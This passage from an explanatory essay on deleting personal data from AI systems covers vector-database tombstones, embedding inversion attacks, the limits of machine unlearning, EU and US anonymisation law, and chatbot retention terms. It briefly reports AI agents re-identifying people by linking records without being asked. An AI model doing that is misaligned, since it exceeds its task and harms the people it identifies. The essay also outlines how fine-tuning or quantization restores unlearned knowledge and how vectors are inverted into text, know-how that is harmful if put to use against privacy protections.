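Soft deletion avoids all this. The database puts a mark, often called a tombstone, on the driver's vector. Searches still travel through it but leave it out of the results, so they spend time on deleted entries. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) describes tombstones with an occasional rebuild of the whole index as the industry standard. *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compared marking points with cutting them out and with rebuilding the index. Marking was the fastest way to delete, but search accuracy kept falling as updates accumulated. Rebuilding gave the best searches.

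Databases therefore do remove deleted vectors, but usually on a schedule chosen for speed. *Optimizer*, a documentation page for the vector database Qdrant, explains that Qdrant divides its data into segments and rebuilds a segment once more than 20% of its vectors are marked as deleted. In a segment of 100,000 vectors, the driver's vector could remain until 20,000 others are deleted, which might never happen in an archive that rarely changes. Under the settings shown there, segments with fewer than 1,000 vectors don't qualify for this cleanup, although a rebuild for any other reason also removes the marked vectors.

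Weaviate, another vector database, cleans up after deletions every 300 seconds by default. But an operator can set a minimum number of deletions per cleanup, and Weaviate's *Vector index* suggests a million as a starting point for a shard (one part of a split database) with 300 million entries. With that setting, one person's deletion would have to wait for cleanup until enough others had accumulated.

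Cleaning the index may not free disk space immediately, even when every tombstone is gone. Somebody building a service that deletes departing users' vectors was told this in the forum thread *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate*, after asking why the storage hadn't shrunk.

Speed may soon be a weaker reason to delay fully removing a deleted vector. Wu and colleagues propose a method that repairs the graph around a deleted vector in about the time an insertion takes, 3 to 19 times faster than competing methods. However, they measured speed and search quality, and a method can do well on both without overwriting the vector's values on disk.

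### Reading deleted vectors from disk

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested what a thief would find in a system's stored files. They put embeddings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles into three systems, deleted 500 from each, and then read the stored files directly, bypassing the search function.

In ChromaDB, the deleted entries no longer came up in searches, but all 500 vectors were still in the index file, practically identical to the originals. The FAISS index tested has no delete function, so an application has to keep track of which entries to ignore. All 5,000 vectors were recovered. The researchers couldn't read Weaviate's files, and inferred that the vectors remained because storage grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. But Weaviate cleans up on a timer and frees space late, so the directory's size is weak evidence of whether a particular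 vector is still there.

Chakraborttii and colleagues then ran the published vec2text inversion model, which guesses a text and corrects it, on the vectors from ChromaDB. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures, from 0 to 1, how long a sequence of words two texts share in the same order. The average was 0.207, which is low, and part of that score comes from words that ordinary English texts share anyway. When they added so much noise to the vectors that nothing of the original was left, vec2text still wrote fluent sentences that scored about 0.073.

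From 98 biographies of living people, the attack recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. In 1,000 invented patient records, it got the surname right in 49.9%, the diagnosis in 28.0% and the sex in 73.4%, though guessing the sex would be right about half the time. It never recovered a date of birth or a record number. As a check, the researchers gave vec2text 200 random vectors, and none of the names it produced matched a patient's surname.

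The attack performed poorly on real clinical text. On 100 intensive-care notes, ROUGE-L was below 0.01, and further training on medical text raised it only to 0.077. A more thorough search reached 0.232, but only among the records the researchers retained. There is solid evidence that the vectors stay on disk in two of the systems, but the harm depends on the text and on who reads it and when. An unreadable vector could become readable once somebody trains a better inversion model.

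A face vector can identify someone without being turned back into a photo. Chakraborttii and colleagues stored vectors of 4,324 photos of 158 people, deleted some and compared the deleted vectors with the remaining ones. This identified the right person 99% of the time, though the pool was very small.

One proposed remedy is to encrypt the vectors of the person who asks for deletion and destroy the key. Without the key, no inversion model, present or future, can distinguish the numbers from noise. Encrypting 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds, and recovery fell to zero. The encrypted entries remain in the graph until a cleanup, and in one test the index then found 90.4% of the correct top ten results.

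Encrypted data can still be read if its key survives deletion. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that SQLite, a common small database, only marks deleted rows as free to overwrite. If a company kept its keys there, a deleted key could remain on the same disk as the data it unlocks. The researchers recommend special hardware that keeps keys apart from the data.

They rate a full rebuild of the index as no protection because a thief may have copied the old file first, but they acknowledge that their own method fails against the same thief. If nobody has copied the file, a rebuild that leaves the vector out and erases the old file also works, but more slowly. Encryption does have an advantage with backups. If the company encrypts each person's vectors under a separate key before making the backup, destroying that key makes the backup copies unreadable too.

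### Search results after a deletion

Even if the numbers disappear from the disk, the deletion might leave a trace in how the system behaves. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace using only searches. They filled ChromaDB with 500 invented personal records and chose 18 targets. For each target, they found a query that returned it first, recorded the top five results, deleted the target and ran the query again. They did this three times per target with different random settings, for a total of 54 trials.

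The deleted record never appeared in the results again, in ChromaDB or in four other systems, but the results shifted. Mukkuzhi and colleagues averaged the top five vectors before and after deletion and measured the distance between the two averages. The median distance was 0.1522 when they deleted the target record, and 0.0412 when they deleted a similar record that hadn't been in the top five. Deleting the target caused the larger shift in 53 of the 54 pairs. It also changed the words in the returned texts more, by 0.285 against 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

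Mukkuzhi and colleagues conclude that the deleted record still influences the index. Most of the shift probably has a simpler cause. Before the deletion the target was one of the five results, and afterwards another record had to take its place. If the other four stay the same, then

shift = ‖x − y‖ / 5

where x is the deleted vector and y its replacement. A shift of 0.1522 implies a distance of 0.76 between them, or a cosine similarity of 0.71, which is plausible for two records on related subjects. A perfect deletion would cause exactly the same shift. The record in the comparison was never among the five results, so removing it should change them much less.

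Leftover influence would show up as a difference between the results after deletion and those of an index that never contained the record. A full rebuild comes closest to this test because it leaves no old links behind, and the shift stayed at 0.1522 after it. This fits better with the shift measuring the record's absence than with a failure of rebuilding, which is how Mukkuzhi and colleagues interpret it. However, they also report that repairing the links around the deleted record cut the shift to 0.0012. That is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because it would require a replacement almost identical to the deleted record.

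Either way, the shift reveals little about the person. To notice it, the attacker must have searched before the deletion, when the record was still in the results, and so already has whatever it contained. Searching again tells the attacker only that something has gone, and even that is uncertain, as five queries gave a detection rate of 61.1%.

Deleting a person's data can help identify them if an attacker has other information. Suppose an attacker saved search results from a chatbot company's index on Monday, with no names in them, and saved them again on Wednesday. If a bus driver has mentioned online that she asked for her data to be deleted on Tuesday, and one message about driving a bus is missing from Wednesday's results, the attacker can link that message to her.

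### Removing a message from a model

No particular weights in a model contain a given training sentence, so nobody can mark the sentence as deleted there. The only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without any copy of it. If the driver's question is in the web pages the company collected as well as in its chat logs, deleting the log entry won't be enough.

Companies look for alternatives to retraining mainly because of its cost. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours of processor time. At an assumed $2 an hour, one retraining would cost about $62 million, and another deletion request might arrive the next day. Retraining is much cheaper if the message went only into a fine-tuned model, because the company can start from its saved base model and repeat only the fine-tuning. A company that keeps chats out of its base models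 can therefore honour deletion requests far more easily.

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed splitting the training data into shards, training a separate model on each and letting the models vote on the answer. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the model whose shard contains it. They also save copies of each model at intervals, so that retraining can start from the last copy made before the record was used. Compared with full retraining, this made unlearning 4.6 times faster on a set of shopping records and 2.5 times faster on photos of house numbers, but only 1.4 times faster on a large set of general images.

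The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. With S shards and K requests that fall on them at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ)

With 20 shards, one deletion request requires retraining 5% of the system. Ten requests affect about eight shards, or 40%, and a hundred affect practically all of them. A company could collect requests and retrain once a month, but the model would still contain the driver's message until the next retraining. For a large chatbot, the bigger obstacle is quality, since a model trained on a twentieth of the text would be less capable. The company would also have to run 20 models for every answer.

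Most work on chatbots therefore uses approximate unlearning, which starts from the finished model and adjusts its weights for a short time. The simplest method runs training backwards. Training changes the weights to make a text more probable, and unlearning changes them to make it less probable. On its own this soon damages everything else the model can do, so most methods add a second goal and minimise something like

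log P(text to forget) − λ · log P(text to keep)

Here P is the probability the model gives to a text, and λ sets how strongly the method favors preserving the model's other abilities. The method takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for a new training run, but the formula doesn't ensure that the information has left the weights.

### Testing unlearning

Mukkuzhi and colleagues describe the aim of unlearning as a model indistinguishable from one that was never trained on the removed data. To test this properly, researchers need such a model for comparison, so they work on a small scale. In *TOFU*, Maini and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each and trained a model on all of them. They then used unlearning methods to try to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors were fictional, the researchers could train a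 second model on the others and be sure it had no information about those left out. None of the methods they tried produced a model that came close to matching the second one.

Pushing the probability too low is also a mistake. A model never trained on the driver's message would give "stiff-person syndrome" a small but ordinary probability after "I drive a bus in Harnwick and have". If an unlearned model gives it almost no probability but gives other rare diseases ordinary ones, someone comparing the probabilities might guess what the company removed.

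Many tests of unlearning only ask the model questions, which can't distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that no longer states it. The studies of books and email addresses showed that further training can bring out text that a model seemed to refuse or be unable to produce. Researchers have tested unlearned models with both further training and compression.

Compressing a model can bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. People who run a model on their own machines often round its weights to four bits, so that each can take only 16 values. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, did this to models after unlearning. When the unlearning method also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after rounding. Such methods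 change the weights very little, and rounding can erase the change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.409 and the available values are 0.05 apart, both numbers become 0.40, and the compressed model is nearly the same as one that never went through unlearning.

Further training can also undo unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had unlearned, then tested them on other unlearned facts that couldn't be inferred from the first group. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so the missing answers must have remained in the weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) found that 16 steps of further training could undo leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge.

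Leaving data out of training has a much more lasting effect than removing it afterward. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on that subject.

These studies mostly removed whole subjects or sets of facts, which is a different problem from removing a single message. The model saw the driver's sentence only once, so the weights may hold almost nothing of it to recover. In that case, the company can't easily show that unlearning had any effect, because the model may not have produced the sentence before unlearning either. Where the model has clearly memorized a detail, the evidence so far gives little reason to treat approximate unlearning as deletion, especially if outsiders can get the weights and train or compress them.

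### Copies already out of reach

Even a perfect deletion acts only on copies that the company still holds. If somebody copied the vector index on Monday and the company destroyed the driver's key on Tuesday, the Monday copy is still readable. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that one stolen backup snapshot gave the same quality of reconstruction as the live files. Deleting data promptly does help against later thefts, so a cleanup every five minutes protects people better than one that waits for 20,000 other requests.

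Deleting logs doesn't remove copies that another organisation already has, as AOL found with its search file. A company that sells its database can include a list of deletion requests, but it can't carry them out on the buyer's computers.

The same goes for published weights. If the company releases a model in spring and the driver asks for deletion in autumn, the company can publish a version without the driver's data, but everyone who downloaded the first version still has it.

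## When the law treats old data as personal again

In the EU, someone who still holds a copy of the driver's message, in an old index or a downloaded model, has duties to her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) only if the copy is personal data. Anyone holding personal data needs a legal ground for keeping it, generally has to inform the people concerned, and has to respond when they ask to see it or have it erased. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so holders can keep it forever or sell it without telling anyone.

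### Two questions about a record

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, data is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if the person it relates to is neither identified nor identifiable.

A holder can rarely avoid the law on the first question, because information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The EDPB gives the example of a taxi firm that records where its cars go to plan better routes. The records also show when each driver takes a break, so they relate to the drivers. The link doesn't have to be obvious, and finding it may require processing the data. A list of 1,536 decimals computed from the bus driver's message can therefore relate to her just as the message does.

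Most disputes are about the second question. In EU law, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their names. The EDPB gives the example of a street camera that shows many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit with a dog. That combination identifies the person. So a shop that recognises a returning customer by her face vector has identified her even if it never learns her name.

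Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if somebody could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". Data holders should consider the cost, the time, the technology available when they process the data, and how that technology is developing. The EU's Court of Justice treats a person as not identifiable when the chance of identification is insignificant in reality, even if it isn't zero. A means doesn't count if it is illegal, is impossible in practice, or would take disproportionate time, money and labor.

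It is getting harder to argue that identifying someone from readable text would take disproportionate effort, now that an agent can search for a transcript's author for a few dollars. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification even cheaper. It thinks cost and time matter mainly when the missing information is scattered or hard to access, and notes that AI may also speed up gathering it if the sources are public.

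### Breyer, SRB and the question of who is holding the data

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the federal government because its websites stored visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify a connection to the internet. Breyer's internet provider gave him a new number each time he connected. The government could see which number had visited which page and when, but only the provider knew which customer had been using it. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that the numbers were still personal data for the government if it had a legal way to identify visitors using the provider's information. German law appeared to offer one, because after a cyberattack the government could go to the prosecuting authorities, who could get the customer's name from the provider.

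*Breyer* shows that data can be personal for a holder who lacks the key, while the SRB judgment of September 2025 shows that it can also be non-personal for such a holder. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took control of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. It invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated, and passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Each comment had a code instead of a name, and only the SRB could trace the code to its author. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte.

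Replacing names with codes is called pseudonymisation. The EDPB's *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* describes it as a safeguard that makes data harder to link to a person but isn't meant to cut the link completely. The Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. If Deloitte had no realistic way to find out who wrote the comments it received from the SRB, they could be anonymous in Deloitte's hands while remaining personal in the SRB's.

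The SRB still lost on its duty to inform people. It had to disclose the recipients to the commenters when it collected their comments, and at that moment it knew who the commenters were. What Deloitte could do with the comments later did not affect that duty.

The EDPB draws some practical rules from these cases. If a company processes data on a client's behalf, data that is personal for the client is personal for the company too. So if the chatbot company rents space in a cloud provider's vector database, the driver's embedding is personal data for the provider, even if the provider couldn't tell it from random numbers. But if a research institute receives coded hospital records for its own independent work, whether they are personal data depends on the institute's own ability to identify the patients.

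The EDPB also treats data as personal if its holder is reasonably likely to transfer it and nobody can rule out that the recipient has the means to identify people. The data is then personal for the transfer, for the recipient, and indirectly for the sender. The outsider with the driver's log could only narrow it down to forty people, but if that outsider were likely to sell the log to the bus company, the log would be personal data for the outsider as well.

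### The three criteria

The draft guidelines set out three criteria for testing whether a data set is anonymous, which update an opinion from 2014. Data that meets all three is safely anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the holder has to investigate further.

Data meets **No Record Isolation** if no combination of its values belongs to only one person. A record here means everything the holder knows to be about the same person, so long histories usually fail. Nearly every subscriber in the Netflix file had a unique list of films. AOL's user numbers created the same problem by joining each person's searches into one record. Embeddings of ordinary messages will nearly always fail too, since two different messages hardly ever have the same vector.

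**No Linkage** means that the data can't be matched to other data about the same people. The EDPB thinks this is likely if the information isn't recorded anywhere else and doesn't correlate with anything that is. Answers to an opinion survey might qualify if the survey didn't ask about age or address. The EDPB warns against relying on small inaccuracies to prevent matching, and cites the Netflix attack.

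Genetic data makes linkage hard to assess because the outside information may come from someone who never sees the data set. Chatzitheodorou (2026) points out in *It's all 'relative'* that keeping relatives from receiving a DNA data set does not stop somebody else from using the relatives' DNA to identify a person in it. Genealogy searches that match crime-scene DNA to a third cousin work this way.

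**No Inference** is met if nobody can use the data to work out something that is both specific to one person and meaningful. In the EDPB's example, a company publishes that its engineers earn a total of €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that five of the six engineers form a team that earns €480,000. The sixth therefore earns €70,000, although neither document contains an individual salary. If only the managers can read the internal report, only they can make this inference.

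Drawing a conclusion about someone isn't always a violation. If a bank learns from old loan records that people in a certain position often fail to repay, it can apply that to a new customer who was never in the records. The EDPB proposes a comparison to distinguish such inferences from leaks. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data with everything about one person removed, and A the process meant to anonymize it. If someone can infer the same fact about the person from both A(D) and A(D′), the inference comes from general patterns. If they can infer it only from A(D), the published data reveals something specific to that person.

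Holders can apply the criteria in two ways. They can examine what each relevant party could realistically do, which the EDPB calls the contextual approach, or they can ignore the differences between parties and assume that any means somebody has might be used. The second, simplified approach is voluntary and can lead a company to treat data as personal when the law doesn't require it. It holds up better over time, though, because a new holder with better tools doesn't change the answer.

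### How anonymous data becomes personal again

The EDPB's view is that re-identification typically becomes likelier over time. If the chance of identification rises until it is no longer insignificant, the EDPB considers the data personal again, and the holder is accountable for what it does with the data from then on. The holder's use of the data while it was anonymous does not become a violation in retrospect.

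The EDPB calls it good practice for holders to reassess the risk periodically, where possible and appropriate. It doesn't set an interval or expect anyone who assessed a data set under the 2014 opinion to repeat the work now. A company can therefore become responsible for personal data without noticing. The draft's best protection against this is its advice to leave a safety margin in the first assessment, so that a modest improvement in somebody's ability to identify people doesn't overturn it.

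The EDPB cautions companies against relying on the argument that nobody who holds the data has a reason to identify the people in it. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and people also identify others by accident or because someone forces them to. AI agents can also identify people by accident. Ko and colleagues found that agents linked records without being asked. The EDPB does allow holders to weigh what re-identification would be worth to someone against the resources it would require.

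Laws against re-identification count for more, since the EDPB assumes that people generally obey the law. Evidence of lawbreaking, weak enforcement or poor security can overturn that assumption. In one EDPB example, a media company gives a local authority data that can identify people only when combined with the company's own files. The authority can't lawfully access those files, so the data is anonymous for the authority. But the company's network security is out of date and hackers have broken into it before. A hacker who intercepted the shared data could also get the files, so the data would be personal for hackers.

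Contractual promises carry less weight than a law. The EDPB accepts them only as a complement to technical measures, because the parties can rewrite or ignore a contract.

A security incident can suddenly change whether data counts as personal. If someone had stolen the SRB's list linking its codes to people's names, anyone with that list and the comments could have identified who wrote each comment. The EDPB wants an organisation that suffers such an incident to work out its role and whether it has to report a breach. The GDPR generally requires it to notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely, and to tell the people affected if the risk is high.

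### One embedding at two dates

An invented case shows how the test works on a single vector. In January 2023 a chatbot company gives a research firm the embeddings of a million messages, including the driver's, for the firm's own research. The firm gets no text, dates or account numbers, and the company keeps its encoder secret. The vectors are personal data for the chatbot company throughout, because it also has the accounts, but it is less clear whether they are personal data for the firm.

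| What the test considers | January 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The data | A unique vector | The same vector |
| Outside information | Harnwick has about forty bus drivers, and few people know that one of them is ill | A newspaper has named the driver and her illness |
| Technology | Known attacks need the encoder | Attackers can translate vectors from an unknown encoder if they have enough of them |
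| Effort | No practical method | Days of work on one graphics processor |
| Status for the firm | Anonymous | Open to argument, and personal if the firm can get the encoder |

In 2023 the vector fails the first criterion because it is unique, so the firm has to assess whether the person could still be identified. Without the encoder, the firm can't match the vector to anything or infer anything from it. Inversion attacks already existed, so the firm should have foreseen better ones, but only someone with the encoder could carry them out. If the firm is unlikely to get the encoder or to pass the vectors to someone who has it, the data is anonymous in the firm's hands.

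By 2026 the firm could use its million vectors to train a translator such as vec2vec, then reconstruct rough texts and look for a bus driver with a nerve disease. That may not work on this message, because the texts reconstructed this way in published tests were garbled. The EDPB doesn't require certainty, but it does require a result precise and reliable enough that someone could treat the driver differently because of it. A regulator could reasonably decide either way on whether the vectors are personal data.

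Most of the doubt disappears if the chatbot company has since published its old encoder. The firm could then take the town, job and illness from the newspaper and try wordings until one matched the vector exactly. For a short message, this would cost very little.

If the driver is identifiable, everyone else's vectors are affected too. The EDPB regards a data set as anonymous only if identification is unlikely for every person in it. A set that mixes personal and anonymous data counts as personal unless the holder treats the parts separately, which the firm can't do because it doesn't know which vectors are risky. The firm therefore needs a legal ground for keeping all one million vectors, and a stricter one for those about health.

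This might not help the driver much. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a data holder that doesn't need to know who people are doesn't have to find out just to comply with the regulation, so the firm wouldn't have to identify her in order to write to her. She could contact the firm herself and supply the wording of her message, but only if she learned that the firm had it. The simplest option for the firm is to erase the vectors, subject to the technical limits of any erasure.

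### Where the draft guidelines stand

The EDPB took comments on its draft on anonymisation from July 8 to October 30, 2026, and doesn't appear to have published a final version since. A final text could take a while. The EDPB (2026) closed the consultation on its guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act on October 31, 2025, and published its report on the replies in September 2026. The anonymisation draft isn't binding in any case. Authorities and courts apply the GDPR and the Court's judgments, which are already in force.

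Before it adopted the draft in July, the EDPB had to consider how to anonymise a real data set. Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission wants Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data, including what people typed and clicked, with rival search engines. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), commented on the plan in a letter of May 5. The planned anonymisation covers only the people who search. If a colleague of the driver searches for her name and her illness, the query is still personal data about her, and the GDPR applies to sharing it.

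A lawyer has accused the EDPB of contradicting itself in that letter. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the EDPB called the click data highly unique but accepted anonymisation backed by contracts. The draft guidelines allow contracts to support technical measures, so the two positions may be compatible, but the more unique the data is, the more its anonymisation depends on the contracts. Talus's letter describes the comments as specific to this case and warns that the same measures might not be enough elsewhere.

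Regulators can also act against companies that wrongly call data anonymous. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million for this. Such a case is simpler than one about data that became identifying over time, because the regulator doesn't have to establish when the data changed status.

### Whether a model contains personal data

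Regulators have disagreed about whether model weights can be personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that large language models don't store any personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns the relations between them into numbers, and the authority argued that no single token or weight refers to a particular person in the way an IP address or a customer number can. It added that a model that prints somebody's correct address might have put it together by chance, and that attacks that extract training data might take so much effort that the law can disregard them.

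If that is right, the driver can't ask a company to erase her sentence from a model. She can object to the company's use of what she typed and to what the chatbot writes about her, and the company must still follow the GDPR when it trains on personal data. But anyone can store the finished weights without having any duties towards her.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board declined to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it, or obtain that data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both assessments must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should decide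 case by case, using evidence such as the developer's documentation and how well the model resisted known attacks.

The research on memorization mostly supports the EDPB. Hamburg's point about tokens describes how the information is stored, but a model that can write out most of a novel has kept the text in some form, and the same could be true of an address. Hamburg's point about chance has more support, because Luo and colleagues found that small models got most of their correct email addresses from clues in the prompt. The EDPB's comparison of A(D) with A(D′) can account for this. If a model trained without a woman's data would still produce her address by combining her name with a common provider, then its correct answer isn't a leak of her training data. The draft guidelines apply the No Inference criterion to models, and treat prompting a model with outside information as a way to violate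 it.

Passing the test once may not be enough, because further training can bring out memorized details that a model didn't give before. If a company publishes the model's weights, somebody is reasonably likely to use further training to extract those details, so the company has to consider more than the version it tested. A model that looked anonymous at release could also stop being anonymous when a better extraction method comes out, and everybody who had downloaded it would then hold personal data.

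The driver's one sentence would probably be very hard to extract. But if the rule for data sets also applies to models, a model that reveals even one person's details isn't anonymous, whether or not hers can be extracted. Few large models trained on the open web could then count as anonymous. People would have a right to erasure that companies can't reliably carry out without retraining. Neither the opinion nor the Hamburg paper binds a court.

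### American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, notes that de-identification has a legal rather than technical purpose, and American law offers several ways to achieve it.

Under HIPAA, the health-privacy law, hospitals and insurers can de-identify a record by removing 18 identifiers, including names, dates, small areas, voice prints and full-face photos, as long as they don't actually know that what remains could identify somebody. Occupation and diagnosis aren't on the list. If the driver's sentence were in a hospital file in a state of 10 million people, the hospital would have to remove "Harnwick" but could keep her job, her illness and the state. Stiff-person syndrome affects perhaps one or two people in a million, so the state would have 10 to 20 patients, and probably only one who drives a bus. The record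 would still count as de-identified unless the hospital knew these details were enough to identify her.

The list also doesn't change when tools improve, so a record that complied in 2012 still complies, however easily an agent can now find the patient. HIPAA's alternative to the list is to have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. According to the US health department's guidance, some experts certify data only for a limited time because technology and the available information change. But data already released doesn't lose its de-identified status just because the certificate expires. If a hospital re-identifies a record, HIPAA applies to it again. HIPAA doesn't cover most chatbots, because it applies to health-care providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, and the maker of a general chatbot is usually none of these.

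A 2012 report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, described a three-part test for companies outside health care. A company should take reasonable measures to de-identify the data, publicly commit not to re-identify it, and require by contract that recipients not re-identify it either. The test relies partly on promises of a kind that the EDPB regards as secondary. The FTC has a way to enforce the public commitment, since breaking it can be a deceptive practice. The test offers less protection against a thief, or against an AI agent that names someone without being asked.

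California's consumer privacy law contains nearly the same three conditions. Assembly Bill 1008, which the state passed in 2024 and which took effect in January 2025, clarified that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed or encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information. This is close to the opposite of Hamburg's position. The bill would probably cover embeddings too, because the formats it lists are only examples.

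California doesn't count publicly available information as personal, so the law may not cover much of what a model has memorized from the web, though it would still cover a private chat like the driver's. The amendment also doesn't specify what a company has to do to a model when someone asks for deletion.

### The dispute over the EU's definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would add a paragraph to the GDPR's definition of personal data to clarify when data is non-personal "for a given entity", in the words of the European Parliament's summary. Information wouldn't be personal for a company that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another company could identify them. It also wouldn't become personal for that company just because a later recipient might be able to identify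 the person.

IAPP (2026) reported that the Commission linked the change to the SRB judgment. A working paper from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, shows how the accompanying text would have used legal bans. For example, a rule that forbids people who receive health data under EU law from re-identifying anyone could make identification unlikely enough for the data to count as non-personal for them.

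EU governments removed the Commission's new definition of personal data from a compromise draft in February 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their agreed position on October 21. It keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament, which must negotiate with the governments before anything can become law, had no position at that point. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading Parliament's work, opposes changing the definition, Tar reported in July in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026). Talks in Parliament have since paused because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation.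 The old definition therefore still applies, and the Commission's version looks unlikely to pass unchanged.

Supporters of a relative test, under which whether data is personal depends on who holds it, argue that a broader test wastes effort. CIPL's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), from a privacy think tank with business members, recommends writing the relative test into the GDPR because companies have limited resources for compliance and should use them on the risks that matter to people. A firm that holds only coded records can't answer someone's request for their data without first identifying that person, which privacy law is supposed to discourage. And if coded data carried the same duties as named data, companies would have less reason to remove the names.

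The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected in a joint opinion. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they were concerned that the proposal would narrow the concept of personal data further than the Court had, and might encourage companies to look for loopholes. Each company would judge its own ability to identify people and would have an interest in understating it. The people in the data would have trouble challenging that judgment, since a company that considers its data anonymous has no duty to tell them it holds the data.

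Neither the EDPB nor the Commission is arguing for an absolute test, in which data is personal for everybody as soon as anybody can identify the person. The Court rejected that test in the SRB case, and the EDPB's draft accepts the ruling. The two sides differ most over later recipients. Suppose the research firm can't identify the driver from its vectors but is likely to sell them to a buyer who can. Under the EDPB's reading, the firm already holds personal data and needs a legal ground for the sale. Under the Commission's text, the mere possibility of such a buyer wouldn't bring the firm under the GDPR. The driver would be protected only once the vectors reached the buyer, who could then identify her.

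The Commission's side can reply that no firm can predict what everyone who might one day get its data will be able to do. The EDPB partly answers this objection by requiring that a transfer be reasonably likely, but a transfer that seemed unlikely in 2023 may become likely if the firm is bankrupt by 2026.

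## Which retention promises hold up, and what supports them

The law may not protect the bus driver until a copy of her message reaches someone who can identify her. Until then, her protection depends mostly on what the chatbot company keeps and for how long, which outsiders know mainly from the company's published terms.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

The table compares the terms for the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The terms come from OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and the companies' pages on memory and deletion.

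| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it | No fixed limit; the user can delete it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Usually about 2 months, and up to 6 months in backups |
| Chat used for training or human review | De-identified copy, no limit given | De-identified copy, up to 5 years | Reviewed chats, up to 3 years |
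| Chat flagged for safety | No limit given | Chat up to 2 years, its safety scores up to 7 years | No limit given |
| Saved notes about the user | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days in logs | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them |

All three companies promise to erase the log entry if the driver deletes her chat, but copies made for training or review may remain. Google's reviewers read a subset of chats, and Google disconnects each one from the user's account before an outside contractor sees it. Google says this is why reviewed chats survive when users delete their activity. If the driver's chat is reviewed, she can't delete the reviewed copy, which still mentions a bus, a town and a rare illness. Google also blurs the location it stores with a chat to an area of more than 3 square kilometres with at least 1,000 users, but this doesn't hide a place name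 typed in the message, such as "Harnwick".

OpenAI sets no time limit on how long it keeps chats that it has de-identified. It promises not to re-identify such data "unless required by law", and its *US privacy policy* has the same wording. But the promise covers only OpenAI's own conduct, and OpenAI also shares de-identified data with third parties.

Anthropic's five-year retention period is about sixty times as long as the time it keeps a deleted chat. But it promises not to use deleted chats in future training. To keep that promise, it must have a way to match a deleted chat to its de-identified copy, so the two probably aren't fully separate. Anthropic acknowledges that deletion doesn't remove a chat from a training run in progress or from a model already trained on it.

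Clicking a feedback button can also lengthen these periods. If the driver gives Claude's answer a thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the data associated with her feedback for five years. Google normally keeps a Gemini user's chats for only 72 hours if she has turned off saved activity. But if she sends feedback, Google also collects up to 24 hours of her chats. If its teams review a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years.

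Gemini draws its personal insights from stored chats, and Google says that deleting a chat stops this use. In ChatGPT, the user has to delete both the chat and the saved note.

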